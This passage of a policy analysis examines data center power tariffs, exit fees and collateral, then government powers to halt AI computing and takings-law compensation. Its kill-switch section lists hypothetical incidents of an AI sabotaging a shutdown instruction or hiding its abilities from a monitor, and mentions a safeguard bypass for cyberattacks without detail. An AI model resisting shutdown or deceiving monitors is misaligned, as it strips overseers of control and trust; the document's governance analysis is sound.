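How much utility customers could lose when a data center leaves also depends on who owns the power plants. In Ohio, utilities own the wires, while competing companies own most of the plants and bear the loss if demand disappears. Dominion Energy Virginia owns both wires and plants, so its customers could lose more.

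### The protections in a large load tariff

Data centers used to buy power on the same terms as factories, often committing to only a year. Latitude Media's *What happens when the biggest customer on the grid can walk away?* counts 25 utilities in 19 states that have filed tariffs specifically for data centers, 18 of them in the last two years. The table compares two of the most important tariffs.

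| Protection | AEP Ohio | Dominion's GS-5 class |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | New data centers above 25 MW | Sites of 25 MW or more with steady demand |
| Contract length | At least 8 years, plus a ramp of up to 4 | 14 years, including a ramp of up to 4 |
| Minimum bill | 85% of contracted capacity at large sites | 85% for lines, 60% for generation |
| Exit fee | Three years of minimum charges, but only from the sixth year after the ramp | All remaining minimum charges |
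| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges, unless credit is strong | $1.5 million per MW, less up to 70% for good credit |
| Notice | Three years to leave after the first term | Three years for each cut in capacity |
| Cutting capacity | Can pass up to 25% to another data center | 20% free, and 30% more if another customer takes it |

Ohio's regulator, the PUCO, approved the first of these in July 2025 after hearings the previous winter. The terms in the table come from AEP Ohio's tariff book (2026). Virginia's utility regulator created the GS-5 class in November 2025 (Virginia SCC, 2025). Its contract terms will apply to customers that sign and first take service from January 2027.

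The contract's length limits how much the customer can owe. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, urged the SCC to require 20-year contracts instead of 14-year ones. FPL, Florida's largest utility, already has a 20-year term, but that is still ten years shorter than the life of a typical grid line (FPL, 2026).

The minimum bill is the share of contracted capacity that a customer must pay for even if it goes unused. Such "take or pay" terms are common in oil, gas and mining, where a seller needs guaranteed revenue before anyone will finance its equipment (Climate Solutions Law, 2026). The minimum averages 79% in the tariffs Latitude Media covers. AEP Ohio applies its 85% minimum to contracted capacity that can start at 50% in the first year and rise in steps to 90% in the fourth. A customer that never switches on still owes charges on its full contracted capacity.

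Dominion's lower minimum for generation makes some sense, since the company can sell a plant's unused output to others. The SCC also applies that minimum to new data centers that buy their power from a competing supplier, because Dominion has to plan for their possible return.

An exit fee is the sum a customer owes for ending its power contract early. Dominion charges every minimum charge left in the contract. AEP Ohio holds the customer liable for the minimum charges until five years after the ramp, then lets it leave by paying three years of those charges. A long ramp therefore makes leaving early more expensive.

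Collateral determines whether the utility will collect what a customer owes. AEP Ohio requires none from a customer with credit ratings of at least A- and A3 and cash worth more than ten times the collateral requirement. Others can provide cash, a letter of credit or a guarantee from an affiliate that passes the same test. According to Utility Dive, the PUCO's one change to the settlement lets a financial sponsor meet the collateral test if it co-signs the contract. This helps when the customer is a special-purpose company, because the sponsor becomes liable for the power bill along with the company it created.

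AEP Ohio can also reassess the collateral if a customer's finances worsen, but a customer in trouble, like the coal and oil companies, may be unable to provide more.

Notice gives a utility time to change its plans, perhaps by canceling a line it has not yet built. FPL asks for two years' notice, while Kentucky Power, a sister company of AEP Ohio, proposed five, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission.

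A customer's right to reduce its contracted capacity can weaken the other protections. If the illustrative campus gave Dominion notice at the end of year 2, its contract would shrink from 1,000 MW to 800 MW at the end of year 5, and the basis of its exit fee would shrink too. Transferring capacity to another customer is safer, since someone still pays for it. AEP Ohio allows a transfer only if it leaves no stranded cost for others or the departing customer covers that cost. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* also requires both customers to attest that neither paid the other anything for the capacity beyond the cost of the transfer. This should discourage companies from hoarding grid capacity to resell.

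### What the illustrative campus would owe

Assume that the campus pays $10 per kilowatt (kW) of capacity each month, drew full power from the start and has an 85% minimum bill. Its minimum charges are

*1,000,000 kW × 85% × $10 × 12 = $102 million a year.*

With nine years left on its contract, it owes $918 million. If it paid in a lump sum at closure, discounting at 6% would reduce the amount to about $694 million.

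The $10 is a cautious assumption. According to a second FPL slide, the utility charges $14.61 per kW for demand and another $11.67 for new generation in its designated zones. Customers must pay at least 70% of the demand charge and all of the generation charge, or about $263 million a year for 1,000 MW. A $10 charge is more plausible for a utility that supplies only the wires.

Under Dominion's rule, the campus would owe the full $918 million. Under AEP Ohio's, it could owe much less. With no ramp, the campus would have just completed the required five years and could leave by paying three years of charges, or $306 million. With a four-year ramp, it would first have to pay for years 6 to 9, for a total of $714 million.

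The next table shows how much collateral each utility would hold, using the same assumed charges for both.

| Terms | At signing | After year 5 | Share of $918 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio, weaker credit | $714 million | $204 million | 22% |
| AEP Ohio, strong credit and ample cash | None | None | None |
| Dominion, no credit reduction | $1.5 billion | $964 million | 105% |
| Dominion, full 70% reduction | $450 million | $289 million | 31% |

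The collateral AEP Ohio requires starts at half of the total charges and falls by one year's charges for every year the customer pays on time. On a 14-year contract, it would reach zero after year 7, with $714 million in charges still to be paid. Dominion releases one fourteenth of its collateral a year, so the amount it holds falls in proportion to what the customer still owes.

This difference matters most in bankruptcy. If the campus went bankrupt at the end of year 5 and owed AEP Ohio the full $918 million, collateral would not cover $714 million of the claim. If the utility recovered 20 cents on the dollar of that amount, it would collect $143 million and be $571 million short. On these assumptions, a Dominion customer with no credit reduction would leave no shortfall.

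Minimum charges also end long before the assets wear out. The table below covers the same $1 billion of lines and, separately, a $2.5 billion power plant. Each has an assumed life of 30 years, and the figures exclude the return on investment.

| Campus leaves after | Unpaid on lines | Unpaid on power plant | Minimum charges left in contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | $833 million | $2.1 billion | $918 million |
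| Year 10 | $667 million | $1.7 billion | $408 million |
| Year 14 | $533 million | $1.3 billion | None |

These tariffs therefore work best when a customer leaves early, at least for lines. A customer that leaves when its contract ends owes no exit fee, even though more than half the cost of the lines is still unpaid. For the power plant, even the exit fee at year 5 covers less than half the unpaid balance, though a utility with its own plants would normally charge more than $10 per kW.

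FPL deals with this by charging separately for new generation. For a 1,000 MW customer, the charge is $140 million a year. A customer that left after year 5 of a 20-year contract would owe the present value of the remaining 15 years of charges, or about $1.4 billion at a 6% discount rate. FPL asks customers rated below BBB for collateral worth ten years of the charge, also $1.4 billion, and asks customers with stronger credit for half as much.

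An exit fee protects other customers only if it reduces the balance they would otherwise pay off. The SCC left open how Dominion should treat exit fees when it next sets rates, and told the company to report each payment and propose how to treat it.

A utility can also avoid much of the risk by building less. A subsidiary of TeraWulf, the developer of the Lake Mariner campus, is taking over a former aluminum smelter site in Hawesville, Kentucky. Kenergy's *Agreement for Electric Service* (2026) provides up to 482 MW through the five circuits that served the smelter. The utilities will generally buy capacity on the regional market a year at a time, and the customer must prepay or post collateral for the whole year. The customer must also deposit the estimated cost of any new equipment. If the data center closes, other customers are exposed to at most a few months of purchases instead of decades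 of debt, but few sites already have a grid connection like the smelter's.

### Early results and new state laws

Data center requests for power from AEP Ohio fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW once the tariff took effect. To stay in the central Ohio queue, developers had 45 days to submit a request and pay for a load study, according to AEP Ohio (2025). They also needed control of a specific site. The study costs at most $100,000, too little to deter a developer planning a $50 billion campus. Many of the dropped requests were therefore probably speculative, since developers often ask several utilities to serve the same project. Some developers may have had real projects but disliked the contract terms, and the totals don't show how many were in each group.

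Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) favors the second explanation, arguing that the long contracts, minimum charges and exit penalties risk driving data centers to other states. That may be true of some projects, but the report also cites estimates, based on signed agreements, that Ohio's data center demand will reach at most 3.7 GW by 2030. AEP Ohio's remaining queue is more than three times as large. Moving also helps a developer less as other states adopt similar terms.

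Screening out speculative requests matters because utilities sometimes buy power before the customer arrives. Companies in the American Electric Power group, which includes AEP Ohio, bought 750 MW for data centers that never came. At the PJM market's price of $329 per MW a day for the year beginning June 2026, that much capacity would cost about $90 million a year. AEP Ohio now requires developers to reimburse all its construction costs if they cancel before connection or delay by more than a year. This requirement would not necessarily cover power the utility had bought in advance.

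The tariffs also leave out many data centers that are already running. AEP Ohio's existing customers keep their old contracts and collateral, with a 60% minimum. In Virginia, the 14-year term and the collateral rule do not apply to contracts signed before 2027, and customers that Dominion served before 2016 are exempt from the minimum charges. If many data centers closed in the next few years, most would be under these older terms.

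Florida, Oklahoma and Delaware each passed a law in 2026 meant to keep other customers from paying the cost of serving very large ones. A law is harder to change than a tariff, which a utility can ask its regulator to revise at any time. AEP Ohio has already amended its data center terms once, in August 2026. Data centers that want the utility's standard power supply must now give 180 days' notice and pay for a separate purchase of power.

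Legislators have been less willing to set specific contract terms themselves. A Maryland bill would have required at least 20 years of service after the ramp-up period, a 90% minimum charge and an exit fee equal to ten years of minimum charges. At the assumed $10 per kW a month, that fee would be $1.08 billion for a 1,000 MW campus. The bill died in committee in 2025, and the 2026 bills that followed focused on connection rules and on requiring data centers to supply some of their own power.

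### Whether data centers lower other people's bills

Some analysts think large data centers can lower other customers' rates rather than raise them. A 2025 study by Energy and Environmental Economics (E3), a consultancy working for Amazon, found that these data centers can pay more than it costs to serve them. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $3 billion a year and a new campus adds $200 million. If the campus pays $250 million, other customers together pay $50 million less than before.

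If the campus instead adds $400 million of costs and still pays $250 million, other customers pay $150 million more. Critics such as the Brookings Institution and Synapse Energy Economics (a consultancy unrelated to the Synapse campus in Alberta) see this as the greater danger, because new plants and lines often cost far more than the old ones whose costs set today's rates.

Virginia's figures support the critics' argument. The SCC compared the return that each group of Dominion's customers contributed in 2024 on the investment made to serve them. The large customers that will make up GS-5 contributed 6.28%, the lowest of any group except outdoor lighting, while the other customers in their old rate class contributed 20.75%. For transmission lines alone, the figures were 3.01% and 22.41%.

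These returns are positive, so the data centers were covering their assigned costs, but other customers were contributing far more for each dollar invested. The figures also depend on how Dominion divides shared costs, and the SCC has ordered the utility to develop new methods, partly because data centers are now driving its growth. E3's claim may still hold for a utility with spare capacity and well-designed rates, but the experience of Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, shows that the benefit is not automatic.

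The argument also applies only while the data center is running. In the favorable example, five years of savings would total $250 million. If the campus then closed and left $833 million unpaid on its lines, with no exit fee, other customers would have been better off without it. E3's optimism therefore depends on a good tariff, which customers need even where data centers currently cover the cost of serving them.

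Flexible demand could make the optimistic case more likely. Latitude Media cites research showing that cutting data centers' use on 15 peak days a year could free 6% to 17% of total system capacity. A utility that needs fewer new plants risks fewer stranded costs if data centers close, but the tariffs Latitude Media reviewed do little to encourage data centers to cut their use at peak times.

### Sites with their own gas plants

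Latitude Media cites a February 2026 analysis that found 56 GW of generation under development at data center sites, about 75% of it fueled by natural gas. Closing a campus that is fully off the grid strands no utility investment in power lines. The plant's owner and lenders take the loss, and clearing the site costs more. A gas utility's other customers may still have to pay if the utility built a pipeline for the plant and recovers the cost through their bills.

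Most sites will probably also want a grid connection. AEP Ohio lets a customer subtract its own generation from its contracted capacity. If the illustrative campus had a 700 MW gas plant, it could contract for only 300 MW from the grid. Its minimum charges would fall to $30.6 million a year, and the charges remaining at the end of year 5 would total $275 million.

This is fair to other customers only if the utility builds for only 300 MW. AEP Ohio therefore requires equipment that instantly cuts the campus's demand by at least the plant's output if the plant fails. Without it, the grid would need enough capacity to supply all 1,000 MW while the campus paid for less than a third of that.

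A gas plant may keep some value after the data center closes, because it could sell power to the grid if the grid operator approved. But it may be less efficient than the large plants it would compete with.

### When a government orders the closure

A data center that closes under a shutdown order would probably still owe its minimum charges or exit fee, though that depends on whether the contract's force majeure clause covers such orders.

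AEP Ohio's standard terms excuse a customer from minimum charges if it cannot take its usual power for more than 15 days because of "fire, explosion, flood, accident, breakdown or acts of God or the public enemy." That list does not include government orders, but another clause excuses the utility from liability for interruptions caused by "orders or acts of civil or military authority." Because both clauses are in the same document, a court would probably treat the difference as deliberate.

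Even an event on the customer's list excuses the customer only temporarily. The customer must work promptly to fix the problem and report every 30 days, and its contract is extended by the length of the interruption. If it decides to close the site permanently, it is no longer excused and owes either its remaining minimum charges or the unpaid cost of the equipment reserved for it, less salvage value. For the illustrative campus, those amounts are $918 million and up to $833 million.

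The Virginia order leads to the same result more directly. A customer owes the exit fee if it "ceases operations or otherwise defaults" during the contract, and the SCC made no exception for government-ordered closures. It did allow planned-maintenance exemptions from the minimum charges. An individual contract could contain its own force majeure clause, so the order does not settle every case.

The owner might also argue in court that the order had destroyed the purpose of the contract. American law sometimes excuses a party on that ground, but judges apply the rule narrowly. An order to switch off computers would not make it illegal to pay an electricity bill, and a minimum bill is meant to be paid even when the customer cannot use the power. The owner would have a better argument if the government had ordered the utility to cut off supply, since the utility would then be charging for a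 service it was not providing.

An Ohio data center can buy its electricity from a competing supplier and pay AEP Ohio only for delivery. Some supply contracts list government orders and decrees as force majeure. Under such a contract, a shutdown order could release the data center from buying electricity while it still had to pay AEP Ohio for delivery.

The minimum charges during a temporary shutdown order would be modest. Six months of them would cost the illustrative campus $51 million, while its lost revenue could reach nearly $2 billion a month if its chips were new. A partial order would do little to lower the power bill, because a campus limited to half power would still pay for 850 MW.

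If the owner were excused, other customers would pay for the lines, although they had no more say in the shutdown order than the owner did. Keeping the owner liable is the better default, because it at least chose to sign a long contract. But this works only if the owner can pay. An order covering many campuses could bankrupt several owners at once and leave no other data centers to take over their capacity. Utilities would then depend on the collateral they already held, which under AEP Ohio's terms might be very little by the later years of a contract.

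## Government power to shut down computing, and the compensation it may owe

An owner that still has to pay for power after a shutdown order will probably ask the government to cover its losses. Whether it has a claim depends on what the government did. Governments have a clear legal basis for refusing permits for new data centers and for cutting power in a grid emergency, but very little for ordering a running facility to stop because of what its AI does. Such an order is also the action most likely to lead to large claims.

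### Pausing new permits

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first American state to pause permits for large data centers. In Executive Order 62, Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's environmental department to stop processing certain permits for building or expanding sites that can use 50 MW or more. The pause lasts until another agency finishes a study of the industry's environmental impact, and the order sets no deadline for that study, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The pause does not affect local permits, so a project that needs only local approval can go ahead.

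New York's legislature had already passed a one-year moratorium with a lower threshold of 20 MW, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Hochul had not signed it by the end of August (Pillsbury, 2026). Moratoria also make up 14 of the 42 local measures that the Federation of American Scientists reviewed. Voters in Monterey Park, California, permanently banned new data centers in June, with 86% in favor.

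Other countries have similar powers. The Dutch government paused permits for the largest data centers for nine months in 2022, and large projects in China have to pass an energy review before construction.

None of these measures shuts down computers that are already running. Developers that had spent heavily before the pause have the best grounds to sue. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers it unsettled whether they have vested rights, meaning a right to finish a project under the old rules. A claim for compensation would be difficult because in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation. New York's pause would become harder to defend if the study lasted many years.

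### Cutting power in a grid emergency

Texas can cut off a running data center, but only when the grid is short of power. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) covers large customers that connect after December 31, 2025. Before they connect, their utility must have a procedure and any necessary equipment for reducing their demand during forced blackouts. The rule exempts critical industrial customers and designated critical natural gas facilities.

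A separate provision covers sites of at least 75 MW whose backup generators can meet half their demand. Once the grid operator has used nearly all its other options, it can have the utility order such a site to run its generators or reduce its load. The law provides no payment for these compulsory cuts, but it also creates a voluntary service that pays large customers to reduce demand, with at least 24 hours' notice.

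Delaware adopted a similar rule in August 2026. Utilities must cut off large users first in an emergency unless those users supply their own generation, according to the Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Matt Meyer Signs Energy Consumer Protection Legislation* (2026). The Delaware General Assembly's *House Substitute 1 for House Bill 233* (2026) limits that exemption to facilities that build new generation in the state or cause someone else to build it.

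The European Union's emergency grid code allows operators to disconnect customers to prevent a wider blackout. Chinese local governments ration power during shortages by ranking industrial users.

These laws apply to power shortages, so a court would probably reject a government order that used them to stop a dangerous AI model. Cutting the grid supply might also fail to stop the computers. The 600 backup generators planned for the Synapse campus would together supply about 1,380 MW, more than its data halls would use, for as long as the diesel lasted.

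### Ordering a running facility to stop

No American statute clearly allows the government to close a data center because of what its AI does. The Commerce Department came close on June 12, 2026, using export controls, which were written mainly for goods and technology sent abroad. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

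The government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards to use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. DW reported that the government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to several conditions.

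The legal basis was new in two ways. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company immediately and without public comment. Such letters are fairly common for chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

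Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the authority plausible, at least for controlling a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). He is more doubtful that it covers all remote use, and argues that Congress should set standards and a process if the government wants to switch models on and off. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to cancel the order.

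The order is a useful precedent for how fast a government can act, but not for who pays when a data center closes, because it removed two models and left the computers free to run others. That is a much smaller loss for the data center's owner than an order to shut down the machines would be.

Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close wire communication facilities and remove their equipment during a war or threat of war. It provides for compensation if the government uses or controls a facility. No court seems to have decided whether a data center counts as a wire communication facility.

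The EU's AI Act gives regulators more explicit power over models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer that withdraws a model from the market does not have to stop using it internally, and the Act does not give regulators the power to close a data center.

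China has the broadest practical experience. Its 2023 rules on generative AI allow regulators to suspend a service that breaks the law, and in 2021 the authorities closed almost the entire bitcoin mining industry. Sichuan province told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines within days. China's measured share of the world's bitcoin computing fell from over 40% that spring to zero by July, although covert mining later brought it back to about a fifth. Many owners shipped their machines to the United States or Kazakhstan. There is no sign that the government compensated them. Chinese law generally requires compensation when an agency withdraws a valid permit in the public interest, but few of the miners are likely to have had a permit that expressly covered mining.

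### Proposals for a shutdown power

Researchers proposed ways to control computing well before Congress took up the idea. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) suggested chips that a regulator could disable remotely. They also described a system that would require several parties to approve a very large training run before it could start, so that no government or company would decide alone. They presented these as ideas to explore and warned that such controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

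In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk, drafted an international agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than the leading models of 2023 needed. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor. Existing models could keep running. Member countries would make the decisions, with advice from a technical body. A companion paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), lists what governments would need to stop AI development in an emergency, starting with knowing where the chips are.

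The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July. The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide when to issue an order, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, as the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) explains. The bill would work like this:

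1. It applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earns at least $500 million a year from them.
2. The Secretary must find that an incident has already happened outside testing. Examples include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage.
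3. The Secretary can then order a proportionate response, from suspending certain users to shutting the system down. The company must preserve the model's weights.
4. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails.
5. The company has 60 days from the order to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

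The definition of an incident is very broad in that it includes any AI system that pursues a goal its developer did not intend. But it would not let the Secretary act on a forecast of harm, however alarming, or against a model that a company used only internally.

A company that defied an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 1,000 MW campus earns roughly $65 million a day, so the fine alone might not persuade a determined company to comply. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would be a stronger threat.

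The bill contains no compensation clause. It also targets the company that operates the AI system, not the owner of the buildings. A widely used model may run at a dozen campuses, so an order could leave all of them partly idle without closing any.

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of an unsafe AI model and let the developer challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). They had not published the text. Blocking a release should cause smaller losses than stopping a service people already rely on, because the model would not yet have many customers.

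### When the US government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. A regulatory taking is a rule that burdens property so heavily that the government owes compensation even though the owner keeps the property. An owner can claim compensation directly under the Constitution, even if the statute doesn't mention it, and a treaty would not remove that right.

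**The general test.** Courts decide most cases by the balancing test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above the station. A court weighs three things:

- how much the rule costs the owner
- how far it interferes with expectations on which the owner reasonably invested
- the character of the government's action, such as whether it resembles a physical seizure or a general rule for the public good

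The Supreme Court ruled for the city. The owner could still run the station as before, and could transfer some of its unused building rights to other sites nearby.

A data center's owner may have a similar problem, because it can often move its chips. Suppose an order permanently bans AI computing at the illustrative campus soon after it opens. If the owner can sell the chips for $18 billion and everything else for $5 billion, it loses 54% of the $50 billion it spent. Courts have denied compensation for much larger percentage losses. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking in a neighborhood where a brickyard was already operating, even though the owner said that his land fell in value from about $800,000 to $60,000.

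If the order covers every campus in the country, the chips may have few buyers. If they fetch $1.5 billion and everything else fetches $2 billion, the loss is 93%. That larger loss would strengthen the owners' claim for compensation, but a rule that applies to everyone is easier to defend as ordinary regulation than one that singles out a company, as Commerce did with Anthropic.

**Land with no remaining use.** *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) created a stricter rule. David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and the state then banned building on them. The Court held that a government must pay when it removes all economically beneficial use of land, unless the use was already unlawful under existing property or nuisance law. As an example of the exception, the Court said a government would not have to pay if it ordered the owner of a nuclear plant to remove it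 after discovering that the plant sits on an earthquake fault.

Few data centers would meet the *Lucas* test, because the land and buildings would still have value as a warehouse or factory. The nuisance exception may matter more than the rule, because it shows how much depends on proof of danger. A government would have a strong case if it could show that a model had disabled a hospital network, but a much weaker one if it relied on expert forecasts that a model might escape human control, since no court has treated running an AI model as a nuisance.

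*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a federal program to support raisin prices, which one year required growers to hand over 47% of their crop. Marvin and Laura Horne refused, and the government fined them about $680,000. The Supreme Court held that the government must pay compensation when it physically takes personal property, just as it must when it takes land. The Court also noted that a rule can make goods worthless without being a taking, because owners of commercial goods should expect regulation.

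If the government orders an owner to switch off its AI chips, the owner must pass the *Penn Central* test to be compensated, but if the government takes the chips away, it probably owes their market value. At the illustrative campus, that could be close to $30 billion when the chips are new, or $3 billion if they are worth a tenth of their original price when the campus closes in year 5. A government short of money therefore has good reason to seal the racks and leave the chips in place, even if removing them would be safer.

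A law that made unlicensed chips illegal might let the government avoid paying compensation. In 2018 the federal government ordered owners of bump stocks, which make a rifle fire faster, to destroy them or hand them in. A federal appeals court denied compensation in 2021, reasoning that existing law already banned machine guns and let the agency that issued the order decide what counted as one. The Supreme Court later held that the agency had misread that law. A similar order against AI chips could not rely on a long-standing ban, so chip owners would have a better case for compensation.

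The table applies these rules to the illustrative campus. The results are predictions, since no court has ruled on a shutdown order.

| Government action | Main test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the computers off for six months | *Penn Central* | Probably no payment, despite nearly $12 billion of lost revenue if the chips are new |
| Bans AI computing at this campus for good | *Penn Central* | Uncertain, but a weak claim if the chips can go elsewhere |
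| Bans large-scale AI computing everywhere | *Penn Central* | Uncertain, with a larger loss but a more general rule |
| Removes the chips | *Horne* | Market value of the chips |
| Takes over the campus and runs it | Physical taking | A fair rent for the period |

A data center's customers would usually get no compensation for a government shutdown. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's output during the First World War, which deprived a buyer of steel it had a valuable contract to purchase. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, so it owed the buyer nothing. A company that had rented computing at a data center campus would be in much the same position.

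An owner can also argue that the order was illegal. A court that agrees will normally cancel the order instead of awarding compensation. Anthropic's customer asked for cancellation, which is more useful than money to a company that wants to keep operating.

### The gold mines closed in 1942

The closest American precedent for a shutdown order is the closure of the country's gold mines during the Second World War. On October 8, 1942, the War Production Board, which directed wartime industry, issued Order L-208. It gave most gold mines 60 days to stop work and exempted very small ones. The board wanted the mines' equipment and skilled workers for copper and other metals that the military needed; it did not consider gold mining harmful. Gold mines had lost their priority for new machinery earlier that year.

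The owners kept their land, ore and equipment, but could earn nothing from them. An amendment in November also barred them from selling some of their machinery without the board's permission. The order remained in force until mid-1945.

In 1952 Congress passed a special law allowing the owners to bring claims. The Court of Claims decided that the government had taken the right to operate several of the mines and owed compensation. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court reversed that decision, and the owners received nothing.

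The Court's main reason was that the government had never occupied or used the mines, or taken possession of their equipment. Seven years earlier, in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.*, it had found a taking when the government took control of a coal mine to prevent a strike. The gold mine owners, by contrast, had only lost income because of a temporary rule. The Court added that such losses were minor compared with the lives and freedom that people give up in wartime without payment.

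Justice John Harlan dissented, arguing that the order had deprived the owners of all use of their mines and that its effect was hard to distinguish from a temporary seizure. The government had singled out one industry so that its workers would go elsewhere.

*Central Eureka* would be a strong precedent for a government that switched off computers temporarily and left them in place. A shutdown order would be easier to defend in one respect, because it would aim to stop a danger from the computing itself, while the gold mines in that case were harmless. But the decision depended heavily on the war, and it came before *Lucas* and *Horne*, which both strengthened owners' rights. It is therefore unclear how far *Central Eureka* would support a permanent order in peacetime.

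### How other countries handled plant closures

Governments that close power plants often pay, sometimes because a court requires it and sometimes to get an agreement.

| Closure | Time allowed | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| German nuclear plants, 2011 | None to 11 years | About €2.4 billion |
| Alberta coal plants, 2016 | 14 years | C$1.36 billion |
| Hemweg coal plant, Netherlands, 2019 | Less than a year | €52.5 million |
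| Newer Dutch coal plants, 2019 | 10 years | None |
| German lignite plants, 2020 | Up to 18 years | Up to €4.35 billion |

A 2002 law capped how much more electricity each German nuclear reactor could produce. In late 2010 the government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. A few months later, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, it reversed the extension and set a closing date for each reactor, the last in 2022.

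Germany's Constitutional Court upheld most of the phase-out in 2016. It held that the law restricted how the companies could use their plants but did not expropriate them, and that legislators could respond to public concern about nuclear risk even though the German plants were no more dangerous than before. However, it required compensation for some of the electricity that the 2002 law had promised and the companies could no longer produce. It also required a remedy for money they had invested during the few months when the extension was in force. In 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion, of which the Swedish company Vattenfall received €1.4 billion. (This was separate from the 2017 waste fund.)

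Germany agreed to pay two lignite companies up to €4.35 billion for closing their plants by 2038. For hard coal, it held auctions in which owners named the payment they would accept to close. In the first auction, it paid €317 million to close about 4,800 MW of capacity, or about €66,000 per MW. Owners who asked for too much risked being ordered to close later without payment, which kept bids low.

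Alberta announced in 2015 that coal power would end by 2030. Federal rules already required its 12 oldest coal plants to close by then, so the province paid only for the six newer ones. It based the payments on the share of each plant's book value that the owner would not have recovered by 2030.

The same method gives the value of notice at the illustrative campus, where $20 billion of buildings and long-lived equipment lose $1 billion of book value a year. If the government orders the campus to close immediately at the end of year 5, $15 billion is unrecovered. Five years' notice from that date would reduce this to $10 billion, and ten years' notice to $5 billion. Five years is also long enough to use up one full set of chips, so an order that let owners run their existing chips but not replace them would cost far less than one that took effect overnight.

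In 2019 the Dutch parliament banned the use of coal to generate electricity. Hemweg, an old plant in Amsterdam, had to close within months, and the state paid its owner €52.5 million. Newer plants could burn coal until 2030 and received no compensation. They included the plant at Eemshaven owned by the German utility RWE, which had opened only in 2015.

RWE and other owners sued, and a court in The Hague rejected their claims in November 2022. The court accepted that the ban seriously affected their property but found that it struck a fair balance between the owners and the public. It reasoned that the companies should have foreseen stricter climate rules when they decided to build, had ten years to adapt, and could still use the plants with other fuels such as biomass.

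### Claims under investment treaties

A foreign owner may also be able to seek compensation through international arbitration, which many treaties allow when a government expropriates an investment or treats it unfairly. Vattenfall sought more than €4 billion from Germany this way and dropped the case as part of the 2021 settlement. RWE sought about €1.4 billion from the Netherlands in 2021 but later withdrew its claim. By then, European courts had ruled that such arbitration between EU investors and EU countries was incompatible with EU law.

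Alberta paid power companies but not Westmoreland, an American company whose mines supplied some of their plants, so Westmoreland sought compensation from Canada. A tribunal dismissed the case in 2022 because the company bringing it had acquired the mines only after Alberta made its decision.

Tribunals often accept that a government can protect public health without paying compensation if it acts in good faith and does not discriminate. Philip Morris lost such a case in 2016 over Uruguay's cigarette packaging rules. The risk for the United States seems small, partly because it has no investment treaty with Japan or the United Arab Emirates, whose investors are prominent in American AI projects. The risk is larger for countries that host American-owned campuses and have an investment treaty with the United States.

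### What made governments pay

Compensation depended more on what the government had promised than on the size of the loss. Vattenfall was paid for old reactors because the German government had promised the nuclear companies a specific amount of production and then prevented it. RWE got nothing for a nearly new power plant because it had a permit to burn coal but no promise that the rules would stay the same.

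American law treats promises similarly. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker had given the government secret test data. The Supreme Court held that the company could claim compensation if the government disclosed data submitted while the law guaranteed secrecy, but not data submitted after the law changed to allow disclosure. A state that attracts a data center by guaranteeing it 20 years of operation could therefore make a later shutdown order much more expensive.

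Transition time helped the Dutch government, but that advantage is the hardest to reproduce with AI. A government can give a coal plant ten years because each extra year adds only a little to climate change, whereas an order responding to a dangerous model may have to take effect within hours. The gold mines show that a government can sometimes close an industry quickly without paying, but only in wartime and for a limited period.

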